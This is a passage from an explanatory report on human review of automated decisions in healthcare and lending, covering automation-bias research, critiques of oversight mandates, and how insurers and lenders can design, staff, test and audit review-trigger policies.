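Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. The comparison doesn't show how they would have rated the same images without any suggestion, and no patient's health depended on the answers. Reviewers who follow a model too readily can still benefit from it if it is seldom wrong. In the Swedish screening trial, radiologists with AI found more cancers than pairs of radiologists without it.

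*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) is a randomised study in which 457 hospital clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Their baseline accuracy without AI was 73.0 percent. Seeing an ordinary model's predictions raised this by 2.9 percentage points. Seeing predictions from a deliberately biased model, such as one that overdiagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over, lowered it by 11.3 points.

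Some of the clinicians also saw an explanation in the form of an image highlighting the parts of the X-ray behind the model's prediction. This should have exposed the biased model, because the model was relying on irrelevant features. Their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points. That was 2.3 points less than the fall without explanations, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. This study therefore doesn't give enough support to laws and guidance that rely on explanations to make review effective, though other kinds of explanation might work better.

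The gain and the loss together give a rough idea of how good a model has to be to improve diagnoses. If a fraction *q* of its predictions were like the biased model's and the rest like the ordinary model's, the average effect on accuracy would be 2.9(1 − *q*) − 11.3*q*. This is zero when *q* is about 20 percent, so a hospital whose model failed this way for more than one patient in five would get better diagnoses if clinicians didn't see its predictions.

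Language models give fluent reasons for their answers, which may make reviewers more likely to accept their mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each worked through six cases with a language model's advice available. For half the physicians, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three of the cases. Those physicians scored 73.3 percent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

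If the whole loss came from the three cases with wrong advice, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. The trial was small and used written cases, but its participants had more training than most insurers' reviewers probably get. The result suggests that telling people a model can be wrong isn't enough.

Reviewers may also lose skill over time. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres where doctors had begun using software to spot growths in the bowel. In colonoscopies done without the software, doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of patients before its introduction and 22.4 percent afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the fall.

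Reviewers can also trust a model too little. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that AI predictions didn't improve radiologists' accuracy on average, largely because radiologists gave the predictions too little weight relative to their own impressions. If an institution just tells its reviewers to be more sceptical, they may therefore reject more correct predictions along with the wrong ones.

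### Loan officers

There is little comparable evidence on loan officers. The best-known experiment on lending, Green and Chen's *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), asked members of the public recruited online to predict whether borrowers would default, with or without an algorithm's estimate. The estimate made them more accurate, but still less accurate than the algorithm alone. They also couldn't judge how accurate they or the algorithm had been, and didn't rely on it more when it performed better. Experienced loan officers might do better, but they might also trust a scorecard too much after using it for years.

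*The Incentive Effect of Scores* (Paravisini and Schoar, 2013) reports a randomised trial with a Colombian bank that lent to small businesses. Credit scores made the bank's loan committees more productive and its lending more profitable. Committees also worked harder when they knew that a score would arrive after their first assessment, which suggests that people take more care when their judgment will be checked. But the researchers didn't plant wrong scores, so the trial can't show how many of a model's mistakes the committees would have caught. A lender will have to test its own officers to find out how many they catch.

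### Green's objection

Ben Green, who co-authored the lending experiment, argues that results like these undermine the usual legal response to algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from various countries. Some prohibit solely automated decisions, some require that people keep discretion, and others require that human involvement be meaningful. The US state health insurance laws use much the same language.

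Green argues that people can't provide the oversight these policies require. They defer to bad advice, override good advice, and can't reliably tell the two apart. He also argues that the policies make matters worse by legitimising tools that shouldn't be in use. An agency can answer doubts about a faulty algorithm by pointing to the employee who makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, the employee takes the blame, although the agency and the vendor chose the tool.

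Required review could leave people worse off if it leads institutions to use less accurate software. Suppose an insurer's software proposes 1,000 denials, 100 of them wrong, and reviewers catch 20 of the mistakes. Patients receive 80 wrongful denials instead of 100, so even weak review helps. But if the insurer, reassured by the reviewers, buys cheaper software that proposes 150 wrongful denials, and reviewers again catch a fifth, patients receive 120. Whether institutions behave this way is an empirical question, and Green has much stronger evidence for his first claim than for his second. However, if the former employees' account is accurate, PxDx closely fits his description, because physicians' signatures made automatic denials look like medical judgments.

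Green would make an agency justify its use of an algorithm before adopting it and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review that justification. He doesn't conclude that software should decide alone.

### Replies to Green

Reviewers sometimes catch errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied workers at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The county gave them a risk score for each report, but a technical fault made some scores wrong. The workers didn't know about the fault, yet they were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when departing from it required a supervisor's approval.

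The workers had information that the radiologists in the mammography experiment lacked. They knew what the caller had said and could look up the family's records, so a wrong score could conflict with other evidence they had. This suggests why the physician in the spinal fusion example is unlikely to catch the software's error if he sees only its two-line summary. Green's first claim is therefore too broad if it means that people can't oversee algorithms at all, but it holds for many of the reviews that institutions set up.

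Another reply is that human review can serve purposes besides accuracy. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price identify several roles a person can play, including correcting errors, justifying a decision, respecting the dignity of the people it affects, and accepting responsibility for it. A patient who is refused an operation may reasonably want a doctor to answer for that decision, even if software would be just as accurate.

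This is a good argument for naming a responsible person, but that person may be blamed for a system she couldn't control. Elish (2019) calls someone in that position a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A doctor who has to sign 50 denials at a time can't explain much about any of them to a patient. An institution that defends review on grounds of accountability shouldn't also advertise it as a check on errors unless it has measured how many errors the reviewers catch.

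### Judging before seeing the output

The most direct remedy for automation bias is to have the reviewer record her own judgment before she sees the model's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two other measures in an online experiment with 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. The measures required participants to decide before seeing the AI's advice, to wait for it, or to ask for it. Taken together, they made participants less likely to accept wrong advice than when they were simply shown the advice with an explanation. Participants liked the most effective designs least, which could matter to an institution that needs its staff to cooperate.

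Results from professionals are less encouraging. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read animal X-rays with help from an AI model. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Committing to an answer first seems to have reduced the model's influence on them without making them better at recognising its mistakes.

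*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared having the AI or the clinician give an opinion first, in a randomised trial of 70 clinicians who worked on diagnostic cases with a language model. Average accuracy was 85 percent when the AI went first and 82 percent when the clinician did, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Clinicians with conventional resources scored 75 percent. But the AI alone scored 90 percent, so clinicians had little to gain by resisting it. Having reviewers judge a case before seeing the AI's opinion is likely to be most useful where the model makes serious mistakes that a reviewer could recognise from the file.

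Insurers and lenders also benefit when a reviewer must decide before seeing the proposed denial. She has to open the file, and her time-stamped first judgment records what she thought without the model. An auditor can then count how often she changed her mind, and in which direction.

### Written reasons and minimum times

A trial on antibiotics provides good evidence that written reasons change professional behaviour. In *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*, Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 47 practices to different measures. One measure required doctors who prescribed an antibiotic for a respiratory infection to type a justification, which appeared in the patient's record. Inappropriate prescribing fell by 7 percentage points more than in practices without the measure.

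The doctors in the trial were justifying their own choice, and colleagues could read what they wrote. A reviewer who agrees with software can copy its reasons, and nothing in the trial suggests that copying them would make her more careful. The Shanghai hospital is a warning, because doctors there could get past a pharmacist's disapproval by typing another reason, and they almost always got the prescription they wanted.

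*Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) helps explain the difference. Students in a simulated flight task made fewer automation bias errors if they expected to have to justify their accuracy or overall performance. Being accountable for other aspects didn't have this effect. Reasons are therefore more likely to help if someone reads them and asks whether the decision was right. They should also cite something specific in the file, such as the page that records the patient's physical therapy, so a reader can check them.

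Minimum review times have weaker support. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that people given more time were less likely to stick to an AI's wrong prediction, and suggested giving extra time to the cases in which the AI is least confident. That would not help with errors the AI makes with high confidence. A fixed minimum would prevent a reviewer from signing 50 denials in ten seconds, but the reviewer could leave a file open while doing something else, and even a ten-minute review may be careless. An institution can at least treat very short times as evidence of failure, because nobody can read a medical record in 1.2 seconds.

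### Known errors and caseloads

An institution can also plant cases with known errors among the real ones, to train reviewers to expect mistakes and to measure how many they catch. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey trained 24 people to diagnose faults in a simulated industrial process with the help of software. Those who had seen the software fail during training checked its later advice more thoroughly than those who had only been warned that it might fail, but their checks were still incomplete.

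Planted cases may also counter the tendency to miss rare targets. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007) tested ways to reduce these misses when only 1 or 2 percent of images contained a target. Several remedies failed, but short practice periods with many targets and immediate feedback reduced misses, and the improvement carried over to later periods with few targets. The participants were looking for objects rather than reading files, so an insurer would have to check whether the same routine helps its physicians.

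The planted files must look real, and reviewers should know that some exist but not which ones. The institution also has to intercept decisions on these files before they are issued, or a fictitious denial could reach a real patient. Feedback should come soon after the decision, while the reviewer remembers what she looked at.

None of these measures is likely to work if reviewers have more cases than they can read carefully. In *The Effect of Faster Reporting Speed for Imaging Studies on the Number of Misses and Interpretation Errors* (Sokolovskaya, Shinde and colleagues, 2015), five radiologists read abdominal scans at their normal speed and then at about twice that speed. The share of scans with a major missed finding rose from 10 to 26.6 percent. This small pilot study doesn't identify a safe number of cases per day, but it does show why a limit should depend on how long careful review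 takes for each kind of case. A physician with six hours for review can read 36 files at ten minutes each, but only 12 if each file takes half an hour.

According to ProPublica, Cigna's monthly scorecards recorded how many PxDx cases each medical director had handled. A doctor who slowed down to read files would have looked less productive. A caseload limit will achieve little if the institution still rewards reviewers for speed.

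### Why an override rate isn't enough

Institutions often report how often reviewers override the model, because the figure is easy to collect. A low rate may mean that the model is good or that the reviewers aren't paying attention. Two invented insurers show the problem:

| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed denials | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong proposals | 20 | 200 |
| Wrong proposals that reviewers reverse | 18 | 18 |
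| Correct proposals that reviewers reverse | 2 | 2 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Wrongful denials issued | 2 | 182 |

Insurer A and Insurer B have identical override rates, yet reviewers catch 90 percent of the model's mistakes at Insurer A and 9 percent at Insurer B. A high override rate is just as ambiguous, since it may come from a bad model or from reviewers who reverse correct decisions. Setting a target for the rate would make it less informative, because reviewers could meet the target by overriding a few cases at random.

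Planted cases can resolve the ambiguity. Let *e* be the share of the model's proposals that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong proposals that reviewers reverse, and *f* the share of correct proposals that they reverse. The override rate is then:

*o* = *ec* + (1 − *e*)*f*

An insurer knows *o* from its records and can estimate *c* and *f* by planting both wrong and correct proposals. It can then work out how often the model is wrong:

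*e* = (*o* − *f*)/(*c* − *f*)

At Insurer B, *f* is 2 in 800, or 0.25 percent. If its reviewers catch nine of 100 planted mistakes, the formula gives a model error rate of (2 − 0.25)/(9 − 0.25), or 20 percent. With only 100 planted mistakes, and allowing only for chance, the true rate could be anywhere from about 11 to 38 percent. Even 11 percent would be a serious problem that the override rate did not show.

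The calculation is valid only if planted mistakes are as easy to spot as real ones. To check this, the insurer can have a second physician decide a random sample of real proposals from the full record, without seeing the software's output or the first reviewer's decision. A third physician can examine the cases where the two disagree. This costs more than counting overrides, but an insurer that issues thousands of denials can afford a sample of a few hundred files.

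A lender can sort the missed cases by type to see what to fix. If credit officers overlook income that is plainly stated in the file, they may need more time or better training. If they miss planted files in which a credit bureau has listed someone else's debts, the lender should first check whether the officers had any information that could have revealed the mistake.

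## How can an institution write a trigger policy that works?

A trigger policy has to settle ten things: the decision it covers, the condition that holds a case for review, the data the software checks, the threshold and the reason for it, the reviewer's qualifications and authority, the information the reviewer sees, the deadline, what happens if no reviewer is free, the record to be kept, and who may change the rule.

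Some published procedures settle a few of these well. Kaiser Permanente names the professionals who may refuse a treatment request, and HUD's handbook gives exact amounts and periods for downgrading a mortgage. By contrast, the sample policy for the bank with a cutoff of 640 sets no deadline, and a manager could narrow its score range on a busy day without violating the policy.

### What each part of the policy prevents

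An institution should define the decisions that need review by what the applicant or patient receives, because staff can change what a decision is called. The eCFR's *Coverage and authorization of services* does this for Medicaid managed care, in which private insurers cover people on low incomes under state contracts. It requires someone with appropriate expertise to make any decision to deny a request or approve less than the doctor asked for. If the rule covered only outright denials, software could approve five of 20 therapy sessions without any clinician looking at the request.

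The trigger condition has to give the same result no matter who applies it. "Hold unusual applications" doesn't work because two officers will disagree about what is unusual, but they can apply "hold proposed denials with a score from 620 to 639" the same way. The policy also has to specify which score to use, because a bank may score the same applicant several times as documents arrive. If the policy refers only to "the score", an auditor can't tell later whether the 619 or the 622 should have counted.

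An institution that writes down why it chose a threshold can tell when the threshold is out of date. For example, if the bank chose 620 because it had only 20 officers, it should reconsider the number when it hires more.

The reviewer needs the expertise to judge the case, the authority to approve it, and no financial reason to refuse it. Medicaid contracts can't let insurers pay reviewers in a way that encourages denying necessary care. An institution shouldn't reward reviewers for speed either.

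The policy should list the documents behind the score or recommendation and require that the reviewer see them. Otherwise, the software may show her only a summary, as in the spinal fusion example. The record of her review lets an auditor check afterwards what she did with the documents. Limits on who may change the policy stop a manager from clearing a backlog by quietly referring fewer cases.

### How many reviewers the policy needs

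Suppose a lender receives 3,000 applications a day, its policy refers 12 percent of them, and each review takes 20 minutes. Reviewers then have 360 files a day:

360 × 20 minutes = 7,200 minutes = 120 hours

If each reviewer has six productive hours a day, the lender needs 20 reviewers at work. If holidays and illness keep reviewers away 10 percent of the time, it has to employ 20/0.9, which rounds up to 23.

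Now suppose 18 percent of applications meet the condition. That makes 540 files and 180 hours of work a day, enough for 30 reviewers. If the lender still has only 20 at work, they finish 360 files and leave 180, so the backlog grows every day. If they take the oldest file first, the wait grows too:

| Working days since the increase | Files waiting | Wait for a new file, in working days |
|---|---|---|
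| 5 | 900 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 1,800 | 5 |
| 20 | 3,600 | 10 |
| 42 | 7,560 | 21 |

Regulation B's 30-day limit includes about 21 working days, so the lender would start missing it after roughly two months. A health insurer with the same workload and a limit of seven calendar days (five working days) would start missing its deadline after two weeks.

Adding ten reviewers after 20 days would stop the backlog from growing, but clearing the 3,600 files already waiting would take ten more reviewers 20 days. Starting with some spare capacity is cheaper. With 24 reviewers at work, the lender could handle a referral rate of up to 14.4 percent without a lasting backlog.

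If reviewers hurry, the backlog may never appear in the lender's figures. To finish 540 files a day, 20 reviewers would have to cut each review from 20 minutes to just over 13. The lender should therefore monitor review times as well as the number of files waiting.

### When time runs out

A policy needs a default for cases that nobody has reviewed in time. The institution can keep holding the outcome, approve the request or deny it. Suppose reviewers haven't reached 180 proposed denials, and would have approved 36 of them:

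| Default | Denials a reviewer would have reversed | Approvals a reviewer would have refused | Cases still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 0 | 0 | 180 |
| Approve | 0 | 144 | 0 |
| Deny | 36 | 0 | 0 |

Denying by default defeats the purpose of the trigger, gives the institution little reason to hire enough reviewers, and would break laws that require a clinician's review before a medical-necessity denial. Holding the case is usually best when the delay is short, but the institution can't hold it past the legal deadline.

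In health insurance that deadline is short. Since January 2026, a federal rule has generally required Medicare Advantage, Medicaid and the Children's Health Insurance Program to decide ordinary prior authorization requests within seven calendar days and urgent ones within 72 hours (CMS, 2024). Insurers must act sooner if the patient's health requires it, and a Medicaid programme must also meet any shorter limit in state law (National Health Law Program, 2025).

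These limits don't cover plans sold on the federal insurance exchange or drugs, some of which have their own deadlines. In April, CMS (2026) proposed extending the seven-day and 72-hour limits to exchange plans from October 2027. It also proposed that those plans decide drug requests within 72 hours, or 24 if urgent. CMS's *Prior Authorization API* still described the rule as a proposal in late September.

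The time starts when the insurer receives the request, not when the software refers it to a clinician, and weekends count. If an urgent request arrives at 5 p.m. on Friday, the insurer must answer by 5 p.m. on Monday. Clinicians who work only on weekdays would have only Monday to review it.

A Medicaid insurer can extend either limit by up to 14 days if the patient asks, or if it can show that it needs more information and that the delay is in the patient's interest. Medicare Advantage insurers can extend the limit for ordinary requests in similar circumstances. A routine shortage of reviewers shouldn't qualify under either rule, because the delay wouldn't be in the patient's interest.

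A Medicare Advantage insurer that holds a request past the deadline has in effect denied it without a clinician's review. Under section 422.568(f) of the regulations, reproduced on FindLaw, failure to give timely notice counts as an adverse decision.

The insurer should instead approve the request shortly before the deadline. Approval commits it to pay, but the patient's doctor still decides whether the treatment is safe. This default also makes the insurer bear the cost of having too few reviewers. The main objection is that doctors could learn to send doubtful requests when reviewers are busy. The insurer can watch for this by counting each doctor's default approvals and reviewing a sample of them afterwards.

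Approval by default is riskier for a lender, because a loan the borrower can't repay harms both her and the bank. The lender also has up to 30 days, which should be enough to pass the file to a more senior officer. It could set a rule in advance for busy periods, such as narrowing the review range to scores from 630 to 639 when the backlog reaches a set size. That is better than leaving the choice to a shift manager, but applicants who score from 620 to 629 would lose their review because of when they applied.

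### Two specimen policies

Both policies are invented examples. An institution would need to use its own numbers and check the text against the law that applies.

Specimen for a lender's proposed denials of personal loans, with a cutoff score of 640:

| Field | Policy |
|---|---|
| Decision covered | Any outcome that gives the applicant no loan or less than she requested. This includes closing an application as incomplete, or as withdrawn without the applicant's written request. |
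| Condition | Hold the outcome if (a) the score is from 620 to 639; (b) the credit report contains a name or date of birth that doesn't match the application, or an account at an address the applicant didn't list; (c) a required field or document is missing; or (d) the software selects the case for a random sample of 2 percent of all other outcomes this policy covers. |
| Data | Use the application, credit report and score as they stood when the software proposed the outcome. Keep every earlier version. |
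| Threshold and reason | Below 620, a review cost more than it was expected to save in the bank's 2025 data. The random sample looks for mistakes that the other conditions miss. Recalculate the range every six months and whenever the model changes. |
| Reviewer | A trained credit officer with authority to approve the loan. Her pay doesn't depend on how many files she finishes or how many loans she approves or refuses. |
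| Evidence | Show the officer the application, full credit report and income documents. She records a provisional decision before she sees the score. She may call the applicant. |
| Deadline | The officer decides within five working days of receiving a complete file. The letter goes out no later than 25 days after the bank received the completed application. |
| No reviewer free | Keep holding the outcome. After five working days, the duty manager gives the file to a qualified officer from another team. On day 20, a senior credit officer decides it before doing other work. If more than 720 files are waiting, the head of credit assigns more reviewers. No outcome covered by this policy goes out while it is on hold. |
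| Record | The condition met, all scores and changes to the data, the model and policy versions, the reviewer's name, the times she opened and closed the file, her provisional and final decisions, and her reasons. |
| Changes | The head of credit risk proposes changes and the chief compliance officer approves them. Neither may have a bonus that depends on loan volume or processing speed. |

Specimen for an insurer's prior authorization denials, excluding drugs, in Medicare Advantage and Medicaid:

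| Field | Policy |
|---|---|
| Decision covered | Any proposal to deny, reduce, shorten or replace a requested service, and any proposal to dismiss or close a request without approving it. |
| Condition | Hold every such outcome, however confident the software is. |
| Data | Use the request, all medical records the plan holds that bear on it, and the published coverage criteria in force that day. |
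| Threshold and reason | There is no threshold. The law requires a qualified professional to review medical-necessity denials. The plan also reviews closures and dismissals because they leave the patient without an approval. |
| Reviewer | A physician or other licensed professional with expertise in the requested service and authority to approve it. Her pay doesn't depend on the number of denials or completed cases. |
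| Evidence | Show the reviewer the full record. She records a provisional judgment before she sees the software's recommendation. For each ground of denial, she cites the page that supports it or lists the records she searched. |
| Deadline | The reviewer decides an ordinary request within five calendar days of its arrival and an urgent one within 48 hours, or sooner if the patient's health requires it. |
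| No reviewer free | When that deadline passes, the medical director on call takes the case. If nobody has decided an ordinary request by the end of the sixth day, or an urgent one within 66 hours, the plan approves it and records that nobody reviewed it. |
| Record | The software's recommendation and version, the policy version, every request for more information, the reviewer's name and licence, the times she opened each document, her provisional and final decisions, her reasons, and the time of the notice. |
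| Changes | The chief medical officer and the chief compliance officer must both approve. The software vendor gives 30 days' notice of any update, and the plan tests the update before using it. |

The lender's identity check could catch the applicant whose score of 600 comes from someone else's debts, because those debts may carry a different address or date of birth. It would probably miss her if the debts belonged to a relative with a similar name at the same address. She would then have only a 1 in 50 chance of a review, through the random sample.

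### Testing before launch

In April 2026, US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on the risks of using models. The new guidance, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, says that banks generally validate a model before first using it. If a bank urgently needs to use a model sooner, it should explain the model's limitations to the people concerned and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely.

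SR 26-2 leaves a bank considerable freedom. It isn't enforceable, and examiners won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against illegal or unsafe practices. The regulators expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI and AI agents, so it doesn't cover a language model that summarises loan files for credit officers.

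The guidance also excludes rule-based software that has no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. A scorecard clearly counts as a model, and so would software that learns which cases to refer. A rule that holds every application scoring from 620 to 639 is harder to classify, because the rule is simple but the bank may have used statistical analysis to choose the range. The bank should test it either way, since a faulty trigger can let mistaken denials go out without review even if the scorecard works as designed.

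Banks may get more guidance later. *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the OCC, which regulates national banks, withdrew the agency's 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring and announced plans to request information on banks' use of AI. The request was still planned in July, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

The cheapest way to test a trigger is to replay past cases. The lender applies the trigger to last year's applications and counts how many it would have held for review on an average day and on the busiest day. The lender must use the data as they stood at the time. If a credit bureau has since removed someone else's debts from an applicant's file, the corrected file won't show whether the trigger would have caught the mistake.

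The lender should also check the trigger against known mistakes. Suppose it reversed 400 denials last year after applicants complained. If the score range would have held 90 of them and the identity check another 110, the two conditions together would have caught half. Many applicants never complain, so officers should also read a random sample of the denials that the trigger would have released.

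SR 26-2 mentions testing a model on data from a different period, which is useful for triggers too. The lender might choose its thresholds using applications from January to September and test them on those from October to December. If the trigger catches a much smaller share of the mistakes in the later months, the lender has probably fitted it too closely to the earlier ones.

After the replay, the lender can run the trigger silently for a few weeks, marking the applications it would hold while the existing process continues. Suppose the replay predicted a referral rate of 12 percent and the silent run produces 18 percent. The lender investigates and finds that a new mobile form often loses the applicant's employer, a required field. Repairing the form should bring the rate down. Without the silent run, the lender would have launched with 20 reviewers and discovered the problem only when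 a backlog formed.

During a silent run, denials that the trigger would have stopped still go out, so officers should read a sample of the marked files within days and correct any mistakes they find. An insurer can't suspend a legally required clinician's review to run the test. A silent run can't show how reviewers will behave under the new policy, so the lender should start with one product or region and plant errors to measure how many the reviewers catch.

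The lender can then adjust the policy, recording the reason for each change. If it narrows the score range because the silent run produced too much work, it should also record how many of the known mistakes the narrower range would miss. SR 26-2 recommends "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by independent experts with enough influence to get things changed. A manager whose costs fall when the software refers fewer cases isn't independent enough to approve a narrower range.

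### How staff and vendors avoid a trigger

An employee can avoid a review by entering a slightly lower income for the applicant, so that a score of 621 becomes 619 and the software automatically denies the loan. An employee who wants to help a friend can raise a score from 637 to 640, and the software will approve the loan.

The lender can look for unusual numbers of scores just outside the range. Suppose 100 proposed denials a week normally score from 615 to 624, with about half on each side of 620. If only chance were at work, the number below 620 would stay between 40 and 60 in about 95 percent of weeks. If it jumps to 80, the lender should check whether the scorecard has changed and then who edited the files. The lender can do this only if the log keeps every score and every change to the data.

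A vendor can weaken a trigger by updating its scoring model. If an update lowers every score by ten points, applicants who used to score from 620 to 629 will fall below the review range and lose their review. Federal Reserve guidance acknowledges that vendors may withhold their code but still advises banks to validate and monitor what they buy. A bank can detect the shift in scores without the code by running the same 1,000 stored applications through the old and new versions and comparing the results.

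A population trigger is easy to avoid if staff can choose the size of the batch. A disparity that is statistically significant across a week's applications may not be significant in any single day's. The policy should therefore fix the period in advance.

Staff can also relabel denials as closures for missing information, since CMS lets an insurer respond to a request by asking for more information. Suppose an insurer handles 10,000 requests in the month before it introduces a policy that covers only denials and 10,000 in the month after:

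| Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 8,500 | 8,500 |
| Denied | 1,200 | 700 |
| Closed for missing information | 300 | 800 |

The insurer could report that denials fell by 42 percent, although no more patients got approval. The figures don't prove that anyone avoided the trigger, since a new request form might have confused doctors. A clinician should read a sample of the 800 closed requests and check whether the insurer already had the records it asked for.

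Medicare Advantage insurers have less freedom to dismiss requests. Section 422.568 lists the permitted reasons, such as an invalid request or the patient's withdrawal, and requires a written notice stating the reason. An auditor can count those notices by reason and check whether any reason became more common after the trigger took effect.

The statistics Medicaid insurers must publish would be less useful for this purpose. They include approval and denial rates but not a separate rate for requests the insurer closed. According to the eCFR, insurers must report the percentage of requests they approved after extending the deadline, but need not separately report those they denied after an extension. They must also publish average and median decision times, which can hide long delays. If an insurer decides 90 requests in one day each and ten in 20 days each, the average is 2.9 days and the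 median is one day.

*AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot* (2026), from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), describes questions that help states assess whether an insurer's AI governance is likely to be effective. Twelve states joined the pilot. According to Fenwick's *NAIC Expands AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot Program to 12 States*, the tool has separate parts on how much AI an insurer uses, how it governs that AI, which systems are high-risk, and what data they use. The commissioners planned to revise the tool and consider adopting it in November 2026.

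An insurer should expect these questions even if a clinician makes the final decision. NAIC (2025) records that the group developing the tool declined to limit it to autonomous decisions, because AI can also influence decisions people make. During that discussion, a participant noted that the NAIC's model bulletin on AI, as Virginia implemented it, covers systems with varying levels of autonomy.

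The association can't force a state to use the tool, but in *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool*, the law firm Foley & Lardner advises insurers to treat a pilot request as an early form of examination. Monitaur's *NAIC AI Evaluation Tool Pilot* reports that regulators want real cases in which a person challenged, changed or stopped an AI output. Monitaur sells AI governance software, so it benefits from making the demand sound urgent, but the request is sensible. An insurer that records only its final decisions couldn't meet it, because nobody could tell what the software had originally proposed.
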